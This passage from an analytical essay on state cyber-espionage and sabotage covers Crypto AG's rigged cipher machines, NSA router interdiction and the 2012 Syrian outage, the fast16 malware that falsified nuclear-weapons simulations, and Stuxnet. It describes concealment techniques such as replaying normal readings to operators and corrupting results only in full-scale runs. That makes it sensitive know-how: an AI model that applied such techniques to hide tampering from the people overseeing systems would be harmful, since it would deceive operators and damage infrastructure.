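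Other uses of the same source were much safer. At Camp David, the Egyptians saw only that the American negotiators seemed well prepared. Around 1980 the NSA learned from Libyan messages that Libya regarded the president's brother, Billy Carter, as a paid informant. The NSA's director privately told the attorney general, and Billy Carter eventually had to register as a foreign lobbyist. While the intelligence stayed inside the government, Libya had no obvious reason to connect the investigation with its cipher machines.

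After the Berlin bombing, Iran questioned Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, who visited the country regularly. Iran had heard rumours for years that American intelligence could read messages encrypted on the company's machines, but it kept using them. Reagan's remarks may have made the access more fragile, but it was still working extremely well two years later, in 1988, when the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages.

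In March 1992 Iran arrested the salesman Bühler in Tehran and held him for nine months. Accounts of the reason differ. Miller told NPR that the interrogators suspected the machines and demanded the truth about them. Crypto Museum reports that the official accusations included spying and bribery but never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested over the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister. Both explanations could be true, since Iran could have taken Bühler hostage and also questioned him about the machines. Reagan's speech came six years before the arrest and does not by itself explain it.

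Bühler could not have given the secret away under interrogation, because nobody had told the sales staff who owned the company. Iran set bail at $1 million, more than Crypto AG could raise. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House refused, so the BND secretly paid the full amount. Bühler came home in January 1993, badly shaken and convinced that the company had not done enough for him. The company dismissed him in March, though its owners would rather have kept him close. Bühler compared notes with Frutiger and, a year later, said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind Crypto AG.

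By then the Germans had decided to leave the operation. Germany had reunified, the Cold War was over, and some of the governments being spied on were Germany's European partners. The company had also stopped making reliable profits. In December 1993 the two services agreed that the CIA would buy the BND's half, and the CIA became sole owner in June 1994. Both services had the same access and faced the same risk of discovery, but discovery would have harmed Germany more. Miller told NPR that German intelligence officers still regret the decision, which they felt politicians had forced on them.

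### Who left and who stayed

Some customers did leave. Egypt, which had complained for years without identifying the real weakness, turned to the Austrian firm Mils. Crypto Museum reports that the BND controlled Mils at the time, though it is unclear how far the control extended to the machines. Iraq's orders largely disappeared because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic equipment. Libya bought from Gretag but seems to have remained a Crypto AG customer, since Der Spiegel still listed it as one in 1996.

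Argentina remained a customer even after the Falklands War of 1982, when it learned that Britain had broken its codes. Miller says that the Americans helped Britain do this. Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy shared the necessary methods instead. The Argentines summoned Kjell-Ove Widman, the Swedish mathematician who secretly managed the rigging inside the company. Widman told them that the eavesdroppers had broken their old analogue voice scramblers, which really were insecure, and that the digital machines were safe. The Argentines accepted this and kept buying. When Chile threatened to switch to the American supplier Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could block one, and Chile also remained a customer.

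Customers had fewer independent suppliers to choose from than they realised. Western intelligence services controlled or influenced many of the other manufacturers, and they smeared Gretag, a rival of Crypto AG. A government that distrusted Crypto AG could build its own machines, as Iraq did, but this required mathematicians it might not have.

The press came close to the truth several times. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun published minutes of a 1975 meeting at which an NSA mathematician had advised Crypto AG's engineers. The company called the story pure invention and continued operating. A credible public accusation apparently was not enough to drive buyers away from Swiss suppliers. According to Swissinfo, Libyan demand for Swiss encryption equipment grew after 2001, and Switzerland approved exports of encryption machines worth 19.5 million francs to Bahrain after protests began there in 2011.

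The CIA sold off the company's business in 2018, two years before the leaked history became public. Earlier exposure had damaged the operation, but the access lost its value mainly because encryption had moved into software, good algorithms were available to everyone, and fewer governments needed Crypto AG's machines.

### When the messages concerned killings

An intelligence service that reads the messages of violent governments will learn of violence that it may be unable to stop without revealing its source. The most serious accusations concern South America in the 1970s. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned the Company* (2020) documents that the machines were used by members of Operation Condor, an alliance of military dictatorships whose secret police hunted dissidents across borders. In *The CIA rigged foreign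 spy devices for years*, Kornbluh (2020) says the machines allowed the CIA to monitor Condor and to listen as generals plotted coups.

In September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and a young colleague, Ronni Moffitt. Kornbluh argues that the decrypted messages may explain why American intelligence failed to prevent the attack. The NSA later resisted requests from the FBI and the Justice Department for help with the murder investigation. More than a year after the bombing, the prosecutor, Eugene Propper, was still complaining that it would be "very unfortunate" if an agency withheld relevant information.

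This shows that the NSA guarded its secrets from American investigators after a murder in Washington, but not that anyone had read a warning beforehand and suppressed it. Intercepted messages can wait days or longer for decryption, and the decrypts that would settle the question remain secret. Even where officials knew of killings and did nothing, their reason may not have been to protect the source, since the US government regarded several of these regimes as allies against communism. Miller told NPR that there is little evidence of any real American effort to stop the violence or expose it.

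Swiss foreign intelligence more clearly withheld information to protect its collection. It learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG, and began gathering technical details so that it could read messages encrypted by the weak machines itself. In 1994 the federal police investigated the salesman Bühler's accusations and questioned him and twenty other people connected with the company. They also asked Swiss intelligence, which, according to the GPDel, replied that it had no indication that foreign services were behind the firm. The police closed the inquiry in 1995 without discovering the owners. The committee concluded that the service had put its own collection and its relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement, and that this decision belonged to politicians. Successive defence ministers never learned of the arrangement.

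The same committee also knew of specific cases in which the decrypted messages had greatly helped the Swiss authorities and army, and it judged that Swiss law allowed the intelligence service to share in the operation. Swissinfo reported that one of its members, Philippe Bauer, called the eavesdropping a service to the country, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. Defenders of the American operation can point out that it helped the mediators of a peace agreement at Camp David. They can also argue that revealing the source to save some people might have prevented a later warning that would have saved others.

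That last argument is sound in principle, for the same reason that patience is valuable in the timing model. But it can excuse inaction in every case, because the future benefits are always uncertain and the agency that claims them also controls the evidence. It holds only if the agency eventually acts on some of the warnings and someone outside the agency can check. The Swiss ministers could not check, and historians still can't, so Kornbluh has asked the CIA and NSA to release the decrypts, starting with those that could help prosecute Condor's crimes in court.

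The owners also put their own employees at risk, since they travelled to dangerous countries to sell machines they believed were secure. The employees' ignorance protected the secret, but it also kept them from deciding for themselves whether the job was worth the danger. Crypto Museum records that Bühler died in July 2018 without learning the full story.

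## Intercepted routers and the Syrian outage

The NSA also spied through equipment from manufacturers it did not control, using a method called interdiction. Its staff diverted parcels of servers and routers (which pass traffic between computer networks) on their way to foreign buyers, put implants in the equipment and sent it on. The main evidence is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from an internal NSA newsletter that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

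The agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), did the work at a secret location. It installed "beacons", implants that contact the NSA some time after the equipment reaches its buyer. According to the article, these operations are among TAO's most productive because they give the agency a way into networks that are hard to enter from outside.

Interdiction puts fewer machines at risk than rigging a production line. In The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a survey of leaked documents on supply chains, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls tampering during design or manufacture highly risky for the attacker. But interdiction requires the agency to learn about each order in time to intercept it. According to a 2013 slide, the NSA studied in detail how a target bought its hardware, then compromised a shipment from a Chinese manufacturer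 meant for a network that carried classified phone calls.

These are officials' accounts of their own successes, and a staff newsletter is unlikely to mention implants that failed or that buyers found.

### Inside Syria's telephone network

The newsletter describes one case at length. The NSA knew that the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment had ordered equipment for its internet backbone, the main lines that carry the country's traffic. The agency altered the equipment and sent it on, and several months later a beacon in it made contact. TAO then explored the backbone and found that Syria's mobile phone network also used it, which the agency had not known. The NSA had never gained access to the mobile network before.

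The agency began copying records that showed who called whom and where they were. It then reached other mobile networks in the region and a switch that let it listen to calls. The article's author called the new access "a real coup".

An intelligence service may therefore learn the value of its access only after starting to use it. In the timing model, the discovery of the phone network raised c, the value of each period's collection, and so strengthened the case for leaving the equipment working. The article mentions only spying, but a backbone router would also have been a good place for sabotage, since whoever controls it may be able to interrupt a large part of a country's communications.

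### What exposure cost

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter article in May 2014, with photographs of NSA staff opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Der Spiegel published a version with fewer redactions in January 2015. Cisco said it had not known about the tampering (WGBH, *A Year After Snowden, U.S. Tech Losing Trust Overseas*, 2014). Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Barack Obama in a letter on 15 May. He warned that the allegations, if true, would hurt global sales of American network technology (Scuiletti, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, 2014), and asked for "new standards of conduct" for the agency's spying (Hesseldahl, *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations*, 2014).

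The evidence of lost sales is thin. Silicon UK's *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying* reports that Cisco had told investors that customers in some developing economies were delaying purchases because of the NSA scandal. Cisco gave no total in that statement, and a company with disappointing sales has a reason to blame somebody else. It made the statement in the same month the photographs appeared, so most of the delays probably reflected the previous year's revelations about the NSA.

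The NSA's clearest setback was that Cisco began working against it. By March 2015 the company was sending some equipment to false addresses to prevent interception, according to Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. This should have made interception harder, though nobody outside the agency can say by how much. There is also no public evidence of how many implants the NSA lost, or of whether the Syrian one was still working when Der Spiegel published the fuller account.

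Unlike the owners of Crypto AG, the NSA did not control the manufacturer, Cisco. Cisco shared the blame for an operation it said it knew nothing about, so it had a strong reason to help its customers avoid another.

### The outage of November 2012

On 29 November 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, nearly the whole country lost internet access within a few minutes. Landline telephones still worked and some people had satellite links, but outsiders who had followed the war through YouTube and other online services could learn much less. Service began to return two days later.

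Snowden offered an explanation in an August 2014 WIRED interview with the journalist James Bamford. According to the passage in Defense One's *Snowden Says the NSA Shut Down Syria's Internet* (2014), an intelligence officer had told him that TAO tried in 2012 to break remotely into a core router at a major Syrian internet provider, which would have given the NSA email and other traffic from much of the country. Instead, the attempt disabled the router and Syria went offline. TAO's staff could not repair the router because it no longer responded. Techdirt's *Syria Dropping Off The Internet In 2012 Was Result Of NSA Hack* (2014) reprints their joke that they could always blame Israel if caught.

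The only source for the story is Snowden, who was repeating what someone else had told him. Nothing published connects the failed router with the equipment that the NSA had intercepted two years earlier.

At the time, the Syrian information minister said that "terrorists" had attacked the lines. Another official blamed technical problems, according to FDD's *Syria's Internet Shutdown Leaves Information Void, May Signal Escalating War* (2012), but outside analysts thought it far more likely that President Bashar al-Assad had ordered the shutdown. The government had done this before, in June 2011.

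*How Syria Turned Off the Internet* (Prince, 2012) supported the analysts with data from the internet company Cloudflare. Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and Syria's announcements had disappeared in an orderly sequence. Prince thought this looked like somebody changing the routers' settings. He added that the four cables connecting Syria to the world were unlikely to have all failed together.

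*Syria offline* (2012), an analysis by Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, questioned this theory because the government's own networks had also gone down, and it would be strange for a government to cut itself off during a war. Its author, Aaron Kaplan, still suspected "network maintenance", meaning that either somebody had phoned an engineer and had the announcements withdrawn, or the company had been upgrading its traffic-inspection equipment. He admitted that nobody really knew. The measurement firm Renesys also said that the data could not show who was responsible.

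Doug Madory, who had worked on the outage at Renesys, published new evidence thirteen years later in *Keeping Syria connected during war* (Madory, 2025). In it, a former senior engineer at the Syrian company, using the pseudonym Mahmoud, says that all the foreign connections ended in a single building in Damascus. By November 2012 they all depended on one 400-kilometre route to the coast, so the number of cables made no difference. On the 29th a link on that route lost power, as links often did during the fighting, and the whole country went offline.

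Mahmoud's explanation is the most convincing of these. He dealt with the outage himself, and his account explains how one fault could disconnect a whole country, including its government. Prince had also recorded two fifteen-minute drops in traffic earlier that week, which are consistent with an unreliable line but also with a rehearsal for a shutdown. Still, Mahmoud is a single witness too. It is also possible that the NSA wrecked a Syrian router on some other day and the officer who told Snowden connected it with the wrong outage.

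### Breaking a machine by trying to spy on it

Whatever happened in Syria, Snowden's story describes a real risk. Installing an implant in a working machine requires changing something in it, and a change that goes wrong can stop the machine. The intruder then causes the same damage as a saboteur, but without choosing a time when it would be useful.

The timing model leaves this risk out because it begins when the owner already has an access. Suppose an attempt to gain an access has a probability q of breaking the machine, at a cost of D to the intruder's government. If the machine survives, the government gains an access worth V. The attempt is worthwhile only if

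(1 − q)V > qD, or equivalently q < V/(V + D)

In the earlier example where a period's intelligence was worth 3, the best policy gave a V of 10.71. If breaking the machine would mean a loss of 100, the attempt makes sense only when q is below about 9.7 per cent. An agency that has tested its implant on an identical router may be confident that q is this low, but one that is guessing at the router's exact setup should not be.

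D is also easy to underestimate because most of the harm would fall on people outside the intelligence agency and wouldn't show up in its budget. Syrians would have lost contact with relatives and access to news in the middle of a war. The agency could also lose intelligence. If the NSA was still receiving Syrian phone records through the internet in 2012, the outage would have interrupted that collection.

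An accident can also cause a false alarm. Some observers feared that Assad had cut the connection to prepare for harsher action against the opposition, but the cause may have been a failed spying operation or a power cut.

### Guessing what an implant is for

If a Syrian engineer had found the beacon inside the altered equipment, they would have known that somebody had tampered with it, but probably not why. A state that found an implant in the cluster training its best AI model would have the same problem.

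The political scientist Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that this uncertainty can push states towards conflict. He builds on the "security dilemma" from international relations, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who then arm as well. In Buchanan's version, a state that wants the option of a serious cyberattack must break into the target's networks well in advance to study them. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in. The NSA, for example, once got into the computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their past victims, future targets and tools. Either kind of intrusion can turn into an attack, since wiping a network's computers takes no more access than watching them. The victim can't tell which kind it has found, so it tends to assume the worst.

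Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, points out that rivals traditionally had reliable information about each other's weapons and were unsure mainly about intentions, whereas in cyberspace they are unsure about both. Accidents make things worse. Buchanan, in Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), cites the Syrian outage as an example, while allowing that it is hard to know whether Snowden's story is true. If spying can break a network by mistake, even a victim who correctly identifies the intruder as a spy has reason to fear the intrusion.

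*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines some clues that help a defender judge whether an implant is meant for spying or attack. An implant in a power grid's control system is more likely to be there for an attack. Small test attacks, or a sudden increase in communication with the implant, may also suggest that an attack is coming. But routine spying can produce the same increase, and an attack can come without it. The intruder can't offer much reassurance either, because admitting to the implant would probably mean losing it, and a promise never to use it for damage would not be believable. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 had originally broken in to spy.

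Buchanan's best evidence about how victims react comes from two American cases. In 1998, during tension with Iraq, intruders broke into US military logistics and communications networks, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt a deployment. Investigators traced the break-in, known as Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, Russian hackers stole information from unclassified American networks in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", though the Russians had only been spying.

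American intelligence agencies later had similar fears about foreign hardware implants. In 2012, an internal reference site quoted by The Intercept warned that tampering could make weapons fail in a crisis and that a doctored power supply might start a fire. The NSA's own interdiction documents from the same period describe successful spying.

### Why the worst guess may be wrong

The political scientist Jon Lindsay accepts that intrusions are ambiguous but doubts that they are so dangerous. In the review symposium by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6*, he notes that states have usually responded to hacking with sanctions, limited covert action or nothing at all. A state that discovers how deeply a rival has penetrated its forces may even make concessions, because it now expects to lose a war. He also argues that cyber operations are so useful for collecting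 intelligence that an intruder will usually not want to risk them on sabotage. The timing model supports this argument, since the best policy was never to sabotage when the intelligence was valuable enough. A defender who understood this would guess that most implants are meant for spying.

Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer, argued that domestic interests cause part of the alarm. Military organisations that want larger budgets and security companies that want customers both benefit when intrusions look frightening. Buchanan replied that a fear can still cause a war if policymakers believe it, whatever its source. Nina Kollars suggested that uncertainty about the culprit could make states more cautious, since they may not want to attack another government over something that private hackers did. Solar Sunrise fits her argument as well as it fits Buchanan's.

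The record so far supports the critics' view of how states respond. Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* found restraint in data on cyber operations from 2000 to 2016, with few operations leading to a response in kind. Even the American government's response to Moonlight Maze, which included hacking Russian computers to gather more intelligence, fell far short of war. Buchanan's two cases therefore support his claim that officials assume the worst, but they do not show that officials then act on that assumption.

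Buchanan agreed in 2018 that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike. He worried about what could happen during a crisis, when leaders would have little time and would already suspect their rival. Buchanan and Cunningham pointed out that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed these capabilities in the mid-2000s, so data from quieter years may be a poor guide to how a crisis would unfold. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) considers the most dangerous case, in which a nuclear-armed state mistakes spying for an attack on its nuclear forces.

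Lindsay's argument about the value of collection is also weaker in a crisis, when states search their networks harder. In the timing model, a state that expects to lose its access soon has more reason to use it for sabotage. The defender may therefore have good reason to fear an implant even if the rival installed it only to spy.

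## Fast16: falsified simulations in a weapons programme

Fast16 was malware that made engineering simulations give wrong answers. The only version researchers have found was compiled in the summer of 2005, probably to delay Iran's research on nuclear weapons. Although Fast16 attacked software rather than hardware, it is the closest known precedent for secretly corrupting a rival's computation. Dark Reading's *20-Year-Old Malware Rewrites History of Cyber Sabotage* reports that researchers consider the method relevant to AI training today. Because the sabotaged computers kept running, a state could have continued to spy on them.

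The first public trace of fast16 appeared in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked stolen NSA tools. One tool contained a list that helped the agency's hackers recognise other intruders' malware on a machine they had just entered. Typical entries were warnings that a file was suspicious or instructions to pull back, but the entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

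Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the American security company SentinelOne, found a copy of Fast16 in 2019 on a public site for scanning suspicious files, but could not work out what it was for. In 2026 the company wanted to test whether AI models could. Guerrero-Saade's colleague Vitaly Kamluk first spent about two weeks taking the malware apart to establish the right answer, and then had the models check his work, according to Fountain and Beras in *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* The company's research arm, SentinelLABS, published the results in April as *fast16* (2026). A month later *Fast16*, by the rival security company Symantec, confirmed which programs the malware attacked and what kind of simulation it spoiled.

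### The same wrong answer on every machine

The two programs are LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial packages that engineers use to simulate car crashes, the strength of materials and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with full-scale simulations of the kind needed to design a nuclear weapon, and only late in a run. An engineer simulating a car crash on the same computer would have got the right answer, and an engineer running a simple test problem to check the program presumably would have too.

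When fast16 did act, it lowered some of the results without crashing the program. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, engineers would have seen what looked like a failed design even if the true figures showed success. They might then have reworked a sound design and seen the next run fail too.

Symantec's own report, however, leaves open whether the false results made good designs look like failures or bad designs look like successes. The first error wastes time, while the second could lead the engineers to build something that doesn't work. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zero Day that faulty calculations probably never reached real equipment, because the engineers would have noticed the bad results first.

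People who distrust a result often run the calculation again on another computer. Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the local network, so a second computer there would give the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS points out that a check on a separate, clean system would have exposed the error. Guerrero-Saade thinks people would have doubted the scientists' competence long before they suspected the computers.

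The developers also tried to keep outsiders from finding the malware. It did not spread beyond the local network, and it did not install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products.

A secret weapons programme is unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack. Albright believes that by 2005 Iran's weapons research continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests, so the engineers had no real explosion to compare with the false results. Crypto AG's customers sent faulty cipher machines back to the manufacturer, but engineers in a hidden weapons laboratory could not easily ask an American software company to check their calculations.

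### Keeping up with the engineers

Malware that alters a program this precisely has to match the exact version in use. Symantec found support for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the operation followed its targets' updates for years. In at least one case, the attackers added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suggest that the engineers had blamed the software for their strange results and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then added support for it.

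To do that, the attackers would have needed to know what the engineers were using. Zero Day, which interviewed the researchers, raises the possibility that the attackers received new intelligence each time the engineers switched. If so, they kept collecting intelligence while the sabotage was under way.

The evidence for this is indirect, and Symantec calls it anecdotal. Researchers have only one version of fast16 from which to reconstruct years of work. The malware's developers may have added the older version because they were slow to obtain a copy, or in case somebody went back to it.

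Even if the attackers were tracking the engineers, they could have done so without fast16. The only reporting function that SentinelLABS describes noted new network connections and passed the details to another program on the same computer. The intelligence could have come from other malware, a human agent or records of software purchases. The attackers also needed some way to deliver each new version, and Zero Day says that they had to get into secure computers with no internet connection. They seem more likely to have combined several kinds of access than to have used one for both spying and sabotage.

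There is better evidence that the attackers collected intelligence before the sabotage began. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis by Reversemode, argues that an operation like this is almost impossible without knowing virtually every internal detail of the target. The attackers had to know which program the engineers used, which kind of simulation mattered, and how much they could change the results without making them absurd. They could have learned some of this from a copy of the software, but not what a particular laboratory was doing with it.

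The NSA's list is another hint. It would need an entry for fast16 only if somebody expected the agency's hackers to find the malware on machines they were entering for other reasons. "Carry on" would also make sense as an instruction to a spy who can work on the same computer without disturbing the saboteur. But the entry is only a few words long and could equally mean that the hackers shouldn't ask questions.

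### Would the engineers have noticed?

Albright thinks the false results would probably have looked normal if fast16 lowered the correct values by only 1 to 5 per cent. Symantec says the figures might seem reasonable to a layman, but an expert could spot inconsistencies because the malware changed some values and left related ones alone. The apparent return to an older version of the software would fit Symantec's view, since engineers would have had less reason to replace a program they trusted.

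The two views are partly about different runs. Two of the three tampering methods Symantec describes introduced the error gradually, so it would start small and grow much larger if the simulation went further. The third made a large cut at once. Albright's estimate applies mainly to the small errors.

Engineers can also notice an error without suspecting sabotage. Albright expects that the engineers noticed that their results were bad and became frustrated when they could not fix them. Symantec's researchers expect that the engineers blamed the software. The engineers do not suspect an intruder in either account, which was all the saboteur needed. Vikram Thakur, one of the Symantec researchers, told Zero Day that in 2005 people still mostly trusted their computers. Engineers who have since read about Stuxnet would probably suspect sabotage much sooner.

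### Who made it, and against whom

The analysts have established from the code what fast16 could do, but they can only infer who used it, against whom and with what result.

Iran is the most likely target. Albright bases this on the timing, the access the malware's developers must have had and its focus on uranium, but says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that Iranians were using both programs in this period. Guerrero-Saade argues that the only known sabotage of this kind in those years was against Iran's nuclear programme. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best-hidden operations against other countries would still be unknown.

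The extent of Iran's weapons work is also uncertain. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, while Israeli and German intelligence believed it had resumed in 2005. If the programme never resumed, fast16 would have had few simulations to falsify.

Computer modelling, however, could have continued despite a halt. When Iran reorganised the programme in 2003, it sorted projects partly by whether they would leave radioactive traces and whether they had a plausible peaceful purpose, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2018). Simulations leave no such traces, and software that simulates car crashes has an obvious civilian use. A later report by the institute (2024) examines Iran's weapons-related modelling after 2016, which makes earlier modelling more plausible but does not prove it.

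The main evidence that the United States or an ally wrote Fast16 is the NSA's list. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that SentinelOne found evidence that the United States may have developed the malware. The code also contains traces of old-fashioned programming tools that SentinelLABS associates with government and military work. Kamluk saw a resemblance to the design of Stuxnet, which reporters widely attribute to the United States and Israel, but the two share no code. The NSA and the CIA told Fountain and Beras that they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply to them.

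The Chinese security firm Antiy accepts that the United States was responsible for fast16 but objects to how SentinelOne presented the discovery. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* disputes the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, because 2010 was only when Stuxnet became public. The objection is correct, since Zero Day reports that preparations for Stuxnet had begun by 2005 and that it reached Iranian machines in 2007.

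Antiy also warns of flawed bridges and dams, because SentinelOne had named programs for designing buildings and modelling water as possible targets. Symantec's later work makes this much less likely, because it confirmed neither program as a target and the tampering it describes applies only to simulated explosions.

Antiy also calls the publication psychological warfare, because it came while the United States was in conflict with Iran. Guerrero-Saade contacted American and Israeli intelligence before publishing, but a researcher might do that out of ordinary caution, and the timing alone does not prove a motive. The news may still have hurt Iran, because its engineers now have reason to wonder which of their past failures were real and whether similar malware is still on their computers.

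### What secrecy cost the saboteur

Nobody has measured how much fast16 delayed anyone. No victim has come forward, and it isn't clear that the victims ever found the malware. Symantec says it would likely have delayed work on building a weapon, and Albright says it could have been "very disruptive". Reversemode thinks it probably succeeded. These are expert judgements about what such malware should do, and none rests on evidence from inside the programme.

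The effect is hard to isolate because Iran's weapons scientists were already struggling with design problems and gaps in their knowledge before 2003, according to documents that Israel obtained from Iran in 2018. Albright thinks that these problems persisted. Sabotage is easier to hide in a struggling programme, because people already expect failures, but the saboteur also cannot easily tell which failures the sabotage caused.

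A spy with access to the engineers' messages might see them complaining about bad results. That would be some evidence that the sabotage was working, but they might have complained without it. A sudden change of software version would be a better sign, but also a warning that the engineers had begun to suspect the software.

Secrecy limited the damage too. Fast16 left most of a laboratory's work alone, avoided protected computers and could not follow the engineers to another site. It destroyed no equipment or designs. Once the engineers repeated their calculations on a clean machine, they would have lost only time and effort, and perhaps colleagues whom their superiors had wrongly blamed. Zero Day infers that the aim was to delay Iran long enough to bring it back to negotiations. If so, the value of the sabotage depended on how diplomats used the extra time.

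The timing model can show when disguised sabotage is worth these costs. In the earlier example where a period's intelligence was worth 3, the owner did best never to sabotage, and the access was worth 10.71. Suppose that disguised sabotage does only a quarter of the damage, but collection continues and the chance of keeping the access drops only from 0.8 to 0.75. The owner now gains s/4 + c in a period of sabotage, and should act when

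s/4 > w(P − S)V

The best policy is to sabotage on a roll of 3 or more, which raises the value of the access to 12.10. So an owner who should never sabotage openly may still benefit from sabotaging in secret, even though each secret attack achieves much less.

That calculation assumes the false results mislead the engineers. If the owner thinks there is only an even chance of this, the best threshold rises to 4 and the access is worth 10.95, hardly more than for listening alone. In practice, the owner would have to guess this probability and might not know even after the attack whether the guess was right.

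Falsified results can also mislead the saboteur's own government. Analysts who read the engineers' discouraging reports without knowing about the sabotage would underestimate how close the designs were to working. The entry in the NSA's list did not tell the agency's hackers what fast16 was, and Fountain and Beras interpret it as an attempt to keep them from finding out. Such secrecy makes a leak less likely, but if it extends to the analysts who estimate the rival's progress, they will mistake the false failures for real ones.

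## Stuxnet and Flame in Iran

Stuxnet was malware that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, between 2007 and 2010. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Flame was a spying tool that infected Iranian computers during the same years. Officials who spoke anonymously to American newspapers said the United States and Israel had built both, though neither government confirmed it.

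### Mapping the plant and testing the weapon

For years the CIA had slipped faulty parts into Iran's nuclear supplies, including power supplies rigged to blow up, but this had little effect. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) draws on interviews with American, European and Israeli officials to describe the replacement, a programme code-named Olympic Games. It began in 2006, when planners proposed to President George W. Bush that they take over the industrial computers controlling the centrifuges.

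Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code inside. The first code was a "beacon" that mapped how the controllers worked with the centrifuges and, over several months, sent the results back to the NSA. The attackers therefore first used their access to spy, and the later sabotage depended on the intelligence they collected. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, was struck by how well the attackers knew the plant.

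The Americans tested the weapon on centrifuges of the same old design as Iran's, which Libya had handed over after giving up its nuclear programme in 2003. The testers spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not realise what it was for. Officials eventually laid the rubble of a wrecked centrifuge on a table in the White House Situation Room. Sanger places this near the end of Bush's presidency, but Zero Day dates the first successful test to early 2006. The earlier date fits better with the first version's arrival in Iran in 2007, though the two accounts may describe different tests.

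Israel contributed technical skill and detailed intelligence about Natanz. The Americans also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant, and several officials told Sanger that the only way to convince the Israelis that the new method worked was to involve them in every part of it.

### The quiet version of 2007

Iran's centrifuges broke so often that its engineers had built a system to cope with the failures. Valves isolated a faulty centrifuge from the rest of its cascade, a group of 164 linked machines, and other valves released excess gas pressure. The first version of Stuxnet took over this system and closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. Meanwhile, operators in the control room saw a looped 21-second recording of normal readings.

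As with fast16, the attackers accepted less damage in return for secrecy, and the attack was rare and limited. According to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*, the code could wait about 30 days for the plant to settle into steady operation, and then attacked only six of a possible 18 cascades. Langner points out that leaving the valves closed could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The code instead stopped early, so that rotors would wear out sooner and appear to fail by themselves.

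This version could spread only inside project files for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007. It could fetch updates from four internet servers disguised as belonging to an advertising agency. That November somebody submitted a copy to a public virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

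Nobody knows whether the quiet version did much harm. Langner thinks it matched the plant so closely that a small change in the equipment could have made it useless, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade. McDonald and colleagues infer from the attackers' change of method that this first version had not fully met the attackers' goals.

### Trading secrecy for reach

The attackers compiled a very different version in June 2009 and two more in March and April 2010. Langner's comparison, with details from McDonald and colleagues, shows how much secrecy the attackers gave up.

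| | 2007 version | 2009 and 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the rotors | Raised the gas pressure | Changed the speed |
| What the control room saw | A recording of normal readings | At most, speeds frozen at their last normal values |
| Ways of spreading | Infected Siemens project files | The same files, plus local networks, shared printers and USB sticks |
| Flaws in Microsoft Windows | None | Several |

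The new attack sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for a quarter of an hour. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, forcing them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Langner notes that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protectors. The attack also blocked the controllers' normal program for up to an hour at a time, which an experienced engineer would eventually have noticed.

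The most practical explanation for the change is that the attackers had lost their access. A mole or a careless engineer could carry the 2007 version straight to the right computer. Without such a person, the code had to reach that computer by spreading, and Langner thinks the new spreading methods were added for this reason. He also allows that outside contractors may have installed the new target, the system that drove the rotors, where the attackers had no direct access.

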